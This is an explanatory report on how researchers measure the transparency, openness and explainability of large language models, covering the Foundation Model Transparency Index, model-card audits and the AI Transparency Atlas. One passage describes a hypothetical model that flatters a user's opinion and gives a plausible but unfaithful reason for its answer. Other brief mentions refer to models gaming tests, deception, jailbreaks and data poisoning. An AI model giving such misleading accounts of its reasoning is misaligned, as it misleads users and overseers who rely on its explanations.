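# Methods for measuring the transparency and explainability of large language models

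## What transparency and explainability mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies also build them into search engines, office software and customer service. Regulators, researchers and customers ask for the models to be transparent and explainable. Roughly, transparency is how much the public can find out about a model and how it was made, and explainability is whether anyone can give a true account of why the model produced a particular answer. People often treat the two as the same thing, and specialists disagree about how to define them.

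### From training data to release

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes a basic model as a next-word predictor, which developers then adapt to answer questions, write code or summarise documents.

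The model that produces those probabilities is a neural network, made of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Programmers don't write the rules behind the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that training consists of showing the model examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes.

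Those examples are the training data, and there are a great many of them. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) cite FineWeb, a collection of web text with up to 15 trillion tokens, and Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion weights. They also point out that the finished weights contain no links back to the training data. Someone who has all of a model's weights therefore still cannot read off what the developer trained it on.

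Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a product, or their own software exchanges text with the developer's computers through a programming interface (an API). A model is proprietary if the developer keeps the weights private and offers only this kind of access, so outsiders can see only its inputs and outputs. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data. Few companies release all three. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, over 90% of notable industry models in 2025 were released without training code.

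*Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an OECD article, describes openness as a spectrum, because a developer can open or restrict each component of a model separately. For example, a developer might publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights private, or publish the weights under a restrictive licence with little documentation.

### Four properties

Transparency is the public availability of information about a model and about how its developer builds, releases and monitors it, though others define it differently. Liao and Vaughan say that no agreed definition exists, and use the word to mean helping people reach an appropriate understanding of a model, which includes explanations of single answers as well as documentation. Hohensinner and colleagues instead class a model as transparent when its architecture and weights are public. *The 2025 Foundation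 Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, calls transparency "a nebulous concept". Defining transparency as public availability is practical because a reviewer can check whether information is public without first deciding whether the model's explanations are true.

Openness is the public release of a model's components, such as weights, code and training data. A developer can be transparent about its training data without being open, for example by describing the data in a report but not releasing it.

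Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's internal workings. Explainability is how well someone can give people a correct and understandable account of why a model produced an output. With a car, interpretability is like understanding how the engine works, and explainability is like being able to tell the driver correctly that the car stopped because the tank was empty.

The literature uses these two words inconsistently. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction as above, treating explainability as outside insight into a model's behaviour that need not reveal its internal mechanisms. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) instead defines explainability as making a model's internal logic understandable as well as its outputs. Hohensinner and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property that a small decision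 tree has and a large language model mostly lacks, and explainability as the activity of producing reasons, often after the fact.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves "interpretable" for models that are simple by design. It classifies "mechanistic interpretability", the study of computations inside a trained network, as explainability. The same experiment can therefore count as interpretability research in one paper and explainability research in another.

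*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that authors sometimes distinguish explainability from interpretability and sometimes use the terms interchangeably. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) attributes the differences largely to the intuitions of separate disciplines. People who work with these methods also disagree. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants called the terms interchangeable, yet 10 tied explainability to a model's outputs and 10 tied interpretability to its internals. At least two participants therefore called the terms interchangeable but also tied explainability to outputs.

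Formal definitions might help, but few papers include them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined the goal. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The 11% is therefore approximate, but the errors would have to be much larger for formal definitions to be common.

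### A correct account and a convincing one

An explanation has to be both correct and understandable, and researchers use separate terms for the ways it can succeed or fail. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Simulatability is how well it lets someone predict the model's answers to new inputs.

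Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight. For example, "the weights turned your question into this answer" is true of every answer a model gives, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular one.

The explanation for a language model's answer often comes from the model itself. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train models to write such text because it improves results in mathematics, coding and science, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Since the purpose of this training is to improve results, the text is not guaranteed to be a record of what caused the answer.

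### Three test cases

A model can be open in only one component, its weights, if anyone can download it but the developer has not said what it trained the model on. Researchers can run experiments on the model's internals and test its explanations without going through the developer. But the model lacks transparency about its data, so outsiders have no list to check for copyrighted books, private records or the questions of a test on which the model later scored well. Hohensinner and colleagues call this a transparency gap.

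A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and being able to download them does not make the model interpretable. Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind a model's output.

This case is common. In an openness index that Stanford HAI reproduces, only two models, K2 Think and Olmo 3, score any points for disclosing their pre-training data, the material used in the first and largest stage of training. Open developers also differ widely in how much they disclose overall. Wan and colleagues gave IBM and AI21 Labs an average score of 81 out of 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30.

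A proprietary model with two hundred pages of documentation can be fairly transparent, depending on what the pages contain. Developers usually publish a model card, a structured description of the model, and often call a longer one that covers safety tests a system card. Length is a poor guide to transparency, since a long card can report test scores in detail without describing the training data.

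The model is not open, however. Outsiders cannot examine its internals, so they must trust the developer's description or question the model and study its replies. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but note that these limits make independent study harder. The documentation also describes the model only in general, which leaves open whether the model is explainable. If a bank uses the model to screen loans, for example, an applicant cannot learn from the system card why the model recommended turning her down.

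The last case is a model that gives a fluent but false reason for its answer. Suppose a user asks whether a tenant may withhold rent and mentions that she thinks so. The model agrees and cites a rule about landlords' duties, but it would have given the opposite answer to a user who leaned the other way. The user's opinion determined the answer, and the stated reason omits it. The reason is plausible but not faithful, so it fails as an explanation.

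Every sentence in the reason may nevertheless be true. The rule may exist and even support the answer. Only the suggestion that the rule produced the answer is false, and a reader cannot detect that by checking the law. Hallucination is a different problem, because the model states something false about the world and a fact-check can catch it. Atakishiyev and colleagues say it remains unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they show users. Transparency and openness do not prevent false reasons by themselves, although researchers have more ways of catching them in a fully open model.

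### Which method measures what

A model can have any of these properties without the others, so researchers use a different method for each. In a documentation review, they score published documents against a fixed list of criteria, called indicators. An indicator usually scores 1 if the information is there and 0 if it is missing. A standardised query is a fixed prompt that researchers give to several models in the same way so they can compare the answers.

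| Property | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by a developer | Documentation review of a company | Public documents and companies' own transparency reports |
| Completeness of documentation | Documentation review of a single model | Model card or system card |
| Openness | Checklist of released components | Weights, code, data and licences |
| Faithfulness | Standardised queries | Answers and self-explanations, before and after a change to the prompt |
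| Predictive value (simulatability) | Experiments with readers | Readers' predictions of the model's answers to new inputs |
| Usefulness | Interviews and surveys | Practitioners' accounts of their work |
| Internal explanation | Experiments on internal mechanisms | Weights, and the signals inside the network as it runs |

Researchers give some of these rows more attention than others. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The count covers only machine-learning conferences, and user studies are more common in human-computer interaction research. It also relies on what papers claim, so it doesn't show how many of the faithfulness tests were sound.

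Three terms describe the quality of a measurement method. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos and then 74 a minute later has poor reliability. Reliability is hard to achieve with language models because, as Liao and Vaughan note, the same prompt can produce different responses, and developers update models without always publishing the details.

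Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is used to measure. Counting the pages of a system card, for example, gives the same result every time but reveals little about transparency.

Coverage is the share of models, developers and questions that a method can be applied to. For example, a test that needs a model's weights excludes proprietary models unless their developers grant access.

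### The missing data on explainability

There is no standard yearly measure of explainability yet. In the overview of its chapter on responsible AI, Stanford HAI writes that "the standardized data needed to track progress over time does not exist" for some parts of the subject, including explainability, privacy and fairness. That sentence does not mention transparency, for which the same chapter reports two indices.

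The chapter's statistics on explainability measure how much attention researchers and businesses give it, rather than how explainable models are. The number of papers on transparency and explainability at six AI conferences rose 14% to 405 in 2025, a count that combines the two subjects. In a survey of businesses run with the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of respondents considered explainability a relevant risk in 2025, down from 40% a year earlier, and 23% were actively working to reduce it. The chapter also describes a 2024 experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner that did measure explainability, in image classifiers trained on pictures of faces.

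These figures cannot show whether language models' explanations have become more accurate. Stanford HAI defines explainability as the ability to provide an understandable rationale for an output, including the key factors that influenced it. To track accuracy from year to year, researchers would need an agreed way to check whether the factors in a rationale are the ones that influenced the output.

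## Disclosure, and how an index scores developers on it

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured disclosure regularly since 2023, while explainability has no regular measure. The index scores each AI company out of 100 on how much it tells the public about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. Most of the models in the index are language models, but it also includes Midjourney's image generator.

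### Three editions

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the index, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It is a composite index, like the United Nations' Human Development Index. The researchers break a vague concept into many small items they can check, then add up the results.

For the first edition of the index, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) drew up 100 indicators and scored ten companies by searching their public documents. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. In 2024 the team kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58, largely because the reports included previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

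For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept 9 of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. The average score fell from 58 to 40.69, but the two are hard to compare because the criteria and the set of companies changed.

### What the indicators cover

The indicators range from a model's raw materials to its users. The 34 upstream indicators concern what goes into a model. Twenty are about training data, including where it came from, how much there is and what the developer paid the people who wrote or labelled it. Nine are about computing, including energy and water use, and the other five cover training methods, cost and staff organisation.

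The 30 model indicators cover the model's size and architecture, who can access it, what it can do, its risks and the measures against them. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including the number of users, the rules for using the model, the reporting of security incidents and the protection of whistleblowers.

Each yes-or-no indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

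The index awards points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that pays its data workers one cent an hour. If it publishes that wage, it earns the point for wages, while a developer that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it earns no point. A high score is therefore not evidence that a company behaves well.

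### How a company gets its score

In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, looking for prominent developers of different types and from different regions. Universities and non-profit developers were not eligible. Seven companies agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten declined or never replied.

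The index scores each company on one model, its flagship as of May 2025. The seven participating companies chose theirs in consultation with the index team, considering how much they had spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. For example, OpenAI's score is for o3 and Google's is for Gemini 2.5.

Companies had four weeks to write their reports and could ask for two more. For the six companies that did not write one, the team searched company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and documents filed with regulators, and an AI agent ran a parallel search. Only official company sources counted, so a company could not earn a point based on a newspaper's account of its training data.

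Two team members then independently scored every indicator for every company, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion.

The companies saw these initial scores and had a week to respond, which in many cases led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and raised its score by 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A final score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exchange. The team publishes the finished reports, so the public also benefits from that effort.

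### Two indicators in detail

Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues thought this too lenient, because it rewarded descriptions as broad as "text generation", which is true of every language model. The 2025 indicator requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training which targets particular skills and behaviour.

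The new question is harder to answer from marketing material. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it writes good code, but only the developer knows whether it trained the model to do so. Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard. The others tended to list their models' strengths without making clear which ones they had aimed for.

The hardware indicator requires developers to disclose the type and amount of the main hardware used to build the model. In 2024 Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a type of chip used for training. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so the total could come from 10,000 chips running for a month or 20,000 running for about 15 days. From the 2025 figure, readers can tell which chip Meta used and roughly how much work the chips did, but not how many there were.

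Wan and colleagues list this as a partial step backwards. Meta probably lost the point because of this change. It scored on only two of the nine computing indicators, and it had also disclosed its carbon emissions and that it trained on its own computers, which would account for those two points.

Because the indicator is scored only 0 or 1, a disclosure can lose a good deal of detail without changing the score. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, and its score stayed the same.

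### A point for not knowing

Some developers cannot answer every question. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much electricity the machines used, because only the provider has the figures. Since 2025, such a company can still earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation.

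The rule makes sense if the aim is to score the developer's candour. A company can't publish what it doesn't have, and a journalist or regulator who knows which provider has the figures knows whom to ask. A vague reference to a provider is not enough. AI21 Labs pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes, but Wan and colleagues still counted it among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

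In 2023, a company could earn a point even by explicitly refusing to share information it had. The 2025 team seems to have been stricter. Amazon wrote that it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models, and Wan and colleagues list it among the companies without a disclosed protocol.

The drawback is that a point no longer guarantees that the public has learned the fact. Writer has a perfect score on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM explained that they lack this information because other businesses run the models. Writer's perfect score seems to come partly from saying what it doesn't know, so a reader who wants the actual numbers has to open the report.

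### The 2025 scores

The table gives each company's total and its percentage on five of the topics. Wan and colleagues report two different totals each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that are consistent with the published average.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computing | Risks | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
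| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% | 80% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 40% | 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 20% | 60% |
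| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 40% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 40.69 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% | 69% |

The average makes the typical company look more transparent than it is. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, it would be 29.6.

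The weakest topic is data properties, which includes the size of the training data, the languages and subjects in it, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it. Eight companies scored zero on this topic, and five disclosed the size of their data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that only IBM gave outside parties access to its data and described it in enough detail for others to replicate. AI21 Labs explained in detail how it acquired its data but, unlike the year before, did not disclose how much it had.

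By contrast, every company, including the two with the lowest scores, had an acceptable use policy that stated who may use its model and for what.

The contrast isn't surprising. A usage policy is a standard legal document that protects the company that publishes it. A list of training data can help people sue the company. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that companies disclose little about computing because they see it as a competitive advantage.

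These incentives can't be the whole story, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is mostly a matter of what each company chooses to prioritise. I would add a qualification to that

 conclusion: the choice is easier for some companies than for others. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their products and may want assurances about its data. Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored only 39, however, so the business model doesn't settle the matter either.

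Companies disclosed test results unevenly. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which also serve as advertising, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Two provided the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen it before.

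Companies also rarely disclose what a model cost, and 11 of the 13 gave no figure. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer reported $7–8 million for its model.

### Why companies withhold information

Some companies now state that they are withholding information. Amazon did so for 33 indicators, Google for 30, and Anthropic for 27. For all 27, Anthropic said the information is proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

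Google's reasons are more specific:

- Details of training data could help attackers poison it, which means planting harmful material where the developer will collect it.
- Figures on computing and architecture could reveal trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier.
- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.
- The total cost of a model is highly confidential business information.
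- Some downstream effects, and the relative importance of distribution channels, are hard to measure.

Google argues that a competitor who knew the amount of computation, the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the data could combine them to work out much of its approach. This is plausible even though IBM is willing to publish such figures, because a company with a small model has fewer secrets to lose. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing were also the most secretive about it.

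Security is a weaker general defence for withholding information. Eight companies satisfied the indicator on measures to protect model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can describe their security in general terms with little or no harm to it.

### The case for scoring disclosure

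Bommasani and colleagues argue that a small group of companies builds technology that affects billions of people, and that outsiders can't hold those companies to account or suggest improvements without knowing what they do. They cite earlier cases in which outside scrutiny worked. For example, when Princeton researchers exposed how advertisers tracked people across the web, some companies stopped the practices that invaded privacy.

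Scoring developers turns a general complaint that AI companies are secretive into 100 specific claims, each of which a company can contest by pointing to a document. The scores also show which disclosures are feasible. In the 2024 edition, 96 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one developer (Stanford CRFM, 2024), which makes it hard to argue that those questions were impossible to answer.

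There is also some evidence that the index makes companies disclose more. The best evidence is the new information in the 2024 reports, which companies published in response to the team's questions. There is also evidence on weight security. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result in their edition of the index partly to disclosures that companies made for it.

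Whether disclosure improves companies' behavior is much less certain. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse, indirect and often hard to measure.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, companies increasingly share information privately instead of publishing it. Regulators may learn a lot this way, but researchers and customers learn nothing. The European Union's AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores from 2026 onwards.

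### Does the index reward form-filling?

The most detailed criticism appeared in October 2023, the month the index launched. Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron wrote it for EleutherAI, a group that develops open models. They had a stake in the index because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models it scored, or belonged to institutions that had.

Critics called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game" because a large company can hire people to write a paragraph for every indicator, useful or not, while a small research group can't. Their best example was GPT-4, which received half the points for methods and basic model information even though, in their view, OpenAI had revealed nothing significant about how it made the model.

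Bommasani and colleagues had already accepted much of this in the original paper. They wrote that developers might game the index by adding minor details on easy indicators. They also said that they had usually rounded half-points up and that some scores might be higher than the documents deserved. They advised using the index alongside other measures of a company's practices. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team said it might raise the threshold.

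The index changed its rules in 2025. Under the capabilities indicator, for example, a company now has to release the code and prompts for a test to count as reproducible. The new rules make empty answers less useful for raising a score, but effort still has a considerable influence, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

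A related complaint was that many questions suit a company selling a service but make no sense for a research model that anyone can download. The makers of such a model don't monitor its users, so they can't report how many people use it. EleutherAI counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to BLOOM-Z. Some companies had a similar problem in 2024 and asked for a "Not Applicable" option, but the yes-or-no scoring didn't allow one. The 2025 edition deals with this partly through the point for not knowing and partly by leaving out developers that aren't companies. Wan and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of AI companies, which is close to how critics had already described it.

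### Is every indicator worth the same?

Each indicator counts for one point, so publishing a model's weights is worth as much as publishing its terms of use. EleutherAI objected that releasing weights and providing access to training data, which researchers regard as fundamental, were together worth only 3 points out of 100.

The index team replied in correspondence that a developer who releases weights earns points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points while its weights were private, so only one point depended on releasing them. The 2025 list is similar, with one point each for open weights, outside access to data, replicable data and released code.

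The critics also noticed that some groups of indicators amount to one question with several levels. In 2023 there were separate points for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and letting third parties evaluate them, which gave limitations three times the weight of a topic with a single indicator. Bommasani and colleagues split questions up because a yes-or-no score can't distinguish a thorough answer from a barely adequate one, and several narrow questions capture more than a single broad one does. But splitting questions also creates the hidden weights that the critics complained about.

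The 2023 paper doesn't really answer criticism of equal weighting itself. It acknowledges that anyone who builds an index has to decide how to weight the indicators, and promises to discuss the shortcomings of that decision, but its limitations section never does.

Wan and colleagues report each company's average across 15 topics, which gives a topic with four indicators the same weight as one with twelve. By that measure, Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, xAI narrowly passes Midjourney, and every other company keeps its place. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the number of indicators per topic.

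The ranking is less robust to treating open weights as the most important factor. If they were worth 20 points instead of 1, DeepSeek and Meta would both overtake Anthropic. Neither weighting is inherently correct. Someone who wants to study a model's internals has good reason to prefer the 20-point weighting, while a business choosing a supplier may care more about data retention and incident reporting. Both would do better to look at the topic scores than at the total.

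### What the indicators cover about explanations

The index covers very little of explainability. Bommasani and colleagues state that their work is not about explaining individual predictions or decisions. The 2025 list has no indicator for whether a company can explain its model's outputs or has tested the explanations its model gives.

The closest indicator is "Intermediate tokens", which concerns whether users can see intermediate text such as a chain of thought. It is one of four indicators on model behaviour policy, so some developers' results can be inferred from their scores on that topic. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned all four points, including this one, while Mistral earned none.

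Another of the four is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Reading it can help explain an answer. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a competitor's product, for instance, the reason may be a line in the system prompt.

Both indicators measure access. In the earlier example of the tenant and her rent, a developer could show the model's whole chain of thought, including the false reason, and still earn the point for intermediate tokens.

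## Documentation completeness and openness, scored model by model

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company one score, based on its flagship model. Someone comparing two models, or looking at one the index leaves out, needs reviews of the individual models. These reviews measure openness and also completeness, which is how many of the relevant facts a model's documentation states.

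Claude Sonnet 4.5 does well on completeness and badly on openness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found Anthropic's the most detailed. Anthropic's documentation covers, for example, the risks of letting the model act on its own and whether it games its tests. But Anthropic keeps the weights private, and Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, lists them as closed.

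Mistral Large 3 is closer to the reverse. Anyone can download its weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page lists no information about the data Mistral used for pre-training or for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to its role. It isn't a perfect opposite, because Mistral opened only one component. A model with every component released and nothing documented would be hard to find, since published code and data already provide much of the information a model card is meant to give.

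### Audits of model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and many developers now publish one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of these cards. Developers had filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

Mamirov and colleagues audited a smaller set of 100 Hugging Face model cards, grading 11 kinds of information as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, about 60% on bias and about 20% on interpretability. These figures overstate how thorough the cards are, because a card counts even if it has only a vague sentence on the topic.

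The two audits seem to disagree about evaluation, which was among the emptiest sections in the 2024 audit and among the fullest in the smaller one. This may be because of how the cards were sampled. Mamirov and colleagues picked a hundred cards to cover different types and sizes of model, which could easily have given them a larger share of well-known models than the sample of 32,000. Their percentages are therefore a rough guide to the site as a whole.

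The smaller audit also shows why this work is hard to automate. The 100 cards had 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 titles, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A simple program that looks for a heading called "Intended use" would miss most of what developers write on the subject, so a person or a language model has to read the text.

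### How the AI Transparency Atlas scores a model

Mamirov and colleagues studied language models. Their Atlas lists topics in eight sections whose weights add up to 100.

| Section | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception, bias |
| Critical risk | 20 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| Model details | 15 | Version, architecture, release date |
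| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Intended users, uses the developer advises against |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Types of input, number of tokens |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, software, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Measures against the risks |

The paper says the sections contain 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. Each subsection has its own weight. For example, documenting tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, is worth 4 points, while documenting energy use is worth 1.

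An automated system then scores each model in four steps:

1. For each subsection, it generates search queries, such as queries about jailbreak tests of the model.
2. It runs them through a commercial search service and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with links to the sources.
3. Three AI agents read the passages independently. Each labels the documentation detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label wins.
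4. The system converts the labels into points and adds them up using the weights.

The paper doesn't specify how many points a "mentioned" label earns, or what happens if the three agents choose three different labels. A reader would need both rules to recompute a score by hand.

Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3, or under 6 cents each. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by comparison, needed human scorers and long correspondence to cover 13. The Atlas doesn't need developers' cooperation, so it can include those that don't answer emails. Mamirov and colleagues plan to use it to track how documentation changes between versions of a model.

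### What the Atlas found

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Across all the models, the largest losses were in the documentation subsections on deception (148 points), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

Deception, hallucinations and child safety are each worth 4 points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. The models lost 74% of the points for deception, 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety. These are real gaps, but their ranking depends partly on the weights. Documentation of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is worth 1 point. If no developer had documented any, the models would have lost only 50 points, and red teaming would have looked like a minor problem.

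xAI's result is the most surprising, since the company tied for last place in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index with 14 points out of 100. Part of the explanation may be timing. The index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also looked at the model card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published in November 2025. The criteria matter too, because xAI did very badly on the index's many indicators for data and computing. In the Atlas, a developer could leave out the sections on data and on implementation entirely and still score 80.

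A hospital will learn more from the Atlas about whether a developer has tested for hallucinations, while an author will learn more from the index about whether a developer trained on her books. Even the developer of a model rated "80% transparent" may not disclose whether it used them.

A more basic problem is that Mamirov and colleagues report no check of the scores against human scorers. They write that they validated the system on vision, multimodal, open and closed models, which shows that it can process many kinds of documentation but not that its labels are right. Using three agents helps if one of them misreads a passage, but all three read the same search results. If the search misses a page of a system card, they will probably all agree that the information is absent. They could also agree on a false positive if, for example, the search returns an outsider's blog post about a model's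 safety and they credit it to the developer.

### Scoring a text by the questions it answers

The Atlas awards points for topics. *An objective metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) instead proposes a score, the Degree of Explainability, that counts the questions a text can answer. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining means answering questions in order to make someone understand.

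To compute the score, a user first lists the aspects of the subject that a text should explain, such as "risk" and "loan decision". Software combines each aspect with generic questions (why, how, what, who and so on) and splits the text into short statements, called details. It then estimates how well each detail answers each question, from 0 to 1. Sovrano and Vitali call this number pertinence. A language model computes it by turning the question and the detail into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. The software also drops details that nearly repeat one another. The average Degree of Explainability is:

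$$\frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{a \in A}\;\sum_{\substack{d \in D_a \\ p(d,\,q_a)\,\ge\, t}} p(d, q_a)$$

Here *A* is the set of aspects, *Q* is the set of generic questions, and *D*<sub>a</sub> is the set of details about aspect *a*. The pertinence of detail *d* to question *q* about that aspect is *p*, and details with pertinence below the threshold *t* don't count. The formula adds up the pertinence of the remaining details, then takes the average over all questions and aspects.

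Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this with a sentence about how aspirin treats pain and inflammation by blocking prostaglandin production. They use four aspects, two questions, a threshold of 0.5 and made-up pertinence values.

| Aspect | Why? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Pain | 0 | 0 |
| Inflammation | 0 | 0 |
| Prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 |

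Two details about aspirin count toward the score, one on what it treats and one on how it works. The details about pain and inflammation don't count because their pertinence values, 0.4 and 0.3, are below the threshold. The final score is the average of 0.50 and 0.55, which is 0.525.

That number means little by itself. The score has no fixed maximum, because every new detail can add to it, and it depends on the threshold. Sovrano and Vitali used 0.15 in their experiments, which would give 0.7 for the same sentence and pertinence values. The score also depends on the language model. For an explanation of a loan decision, one model gave 0.83 and another gave 0.63. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two texts on the same subject, with the same settings, than for setting a pass mark.

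Sovrano and Vitali tested a program that decides on loans and one that predicts heart disease, each with and without its explanations, and the results were as expected. Removing the explanation of the loan decision lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.22 with one language model and from 0.63 to 0.19 with the other.

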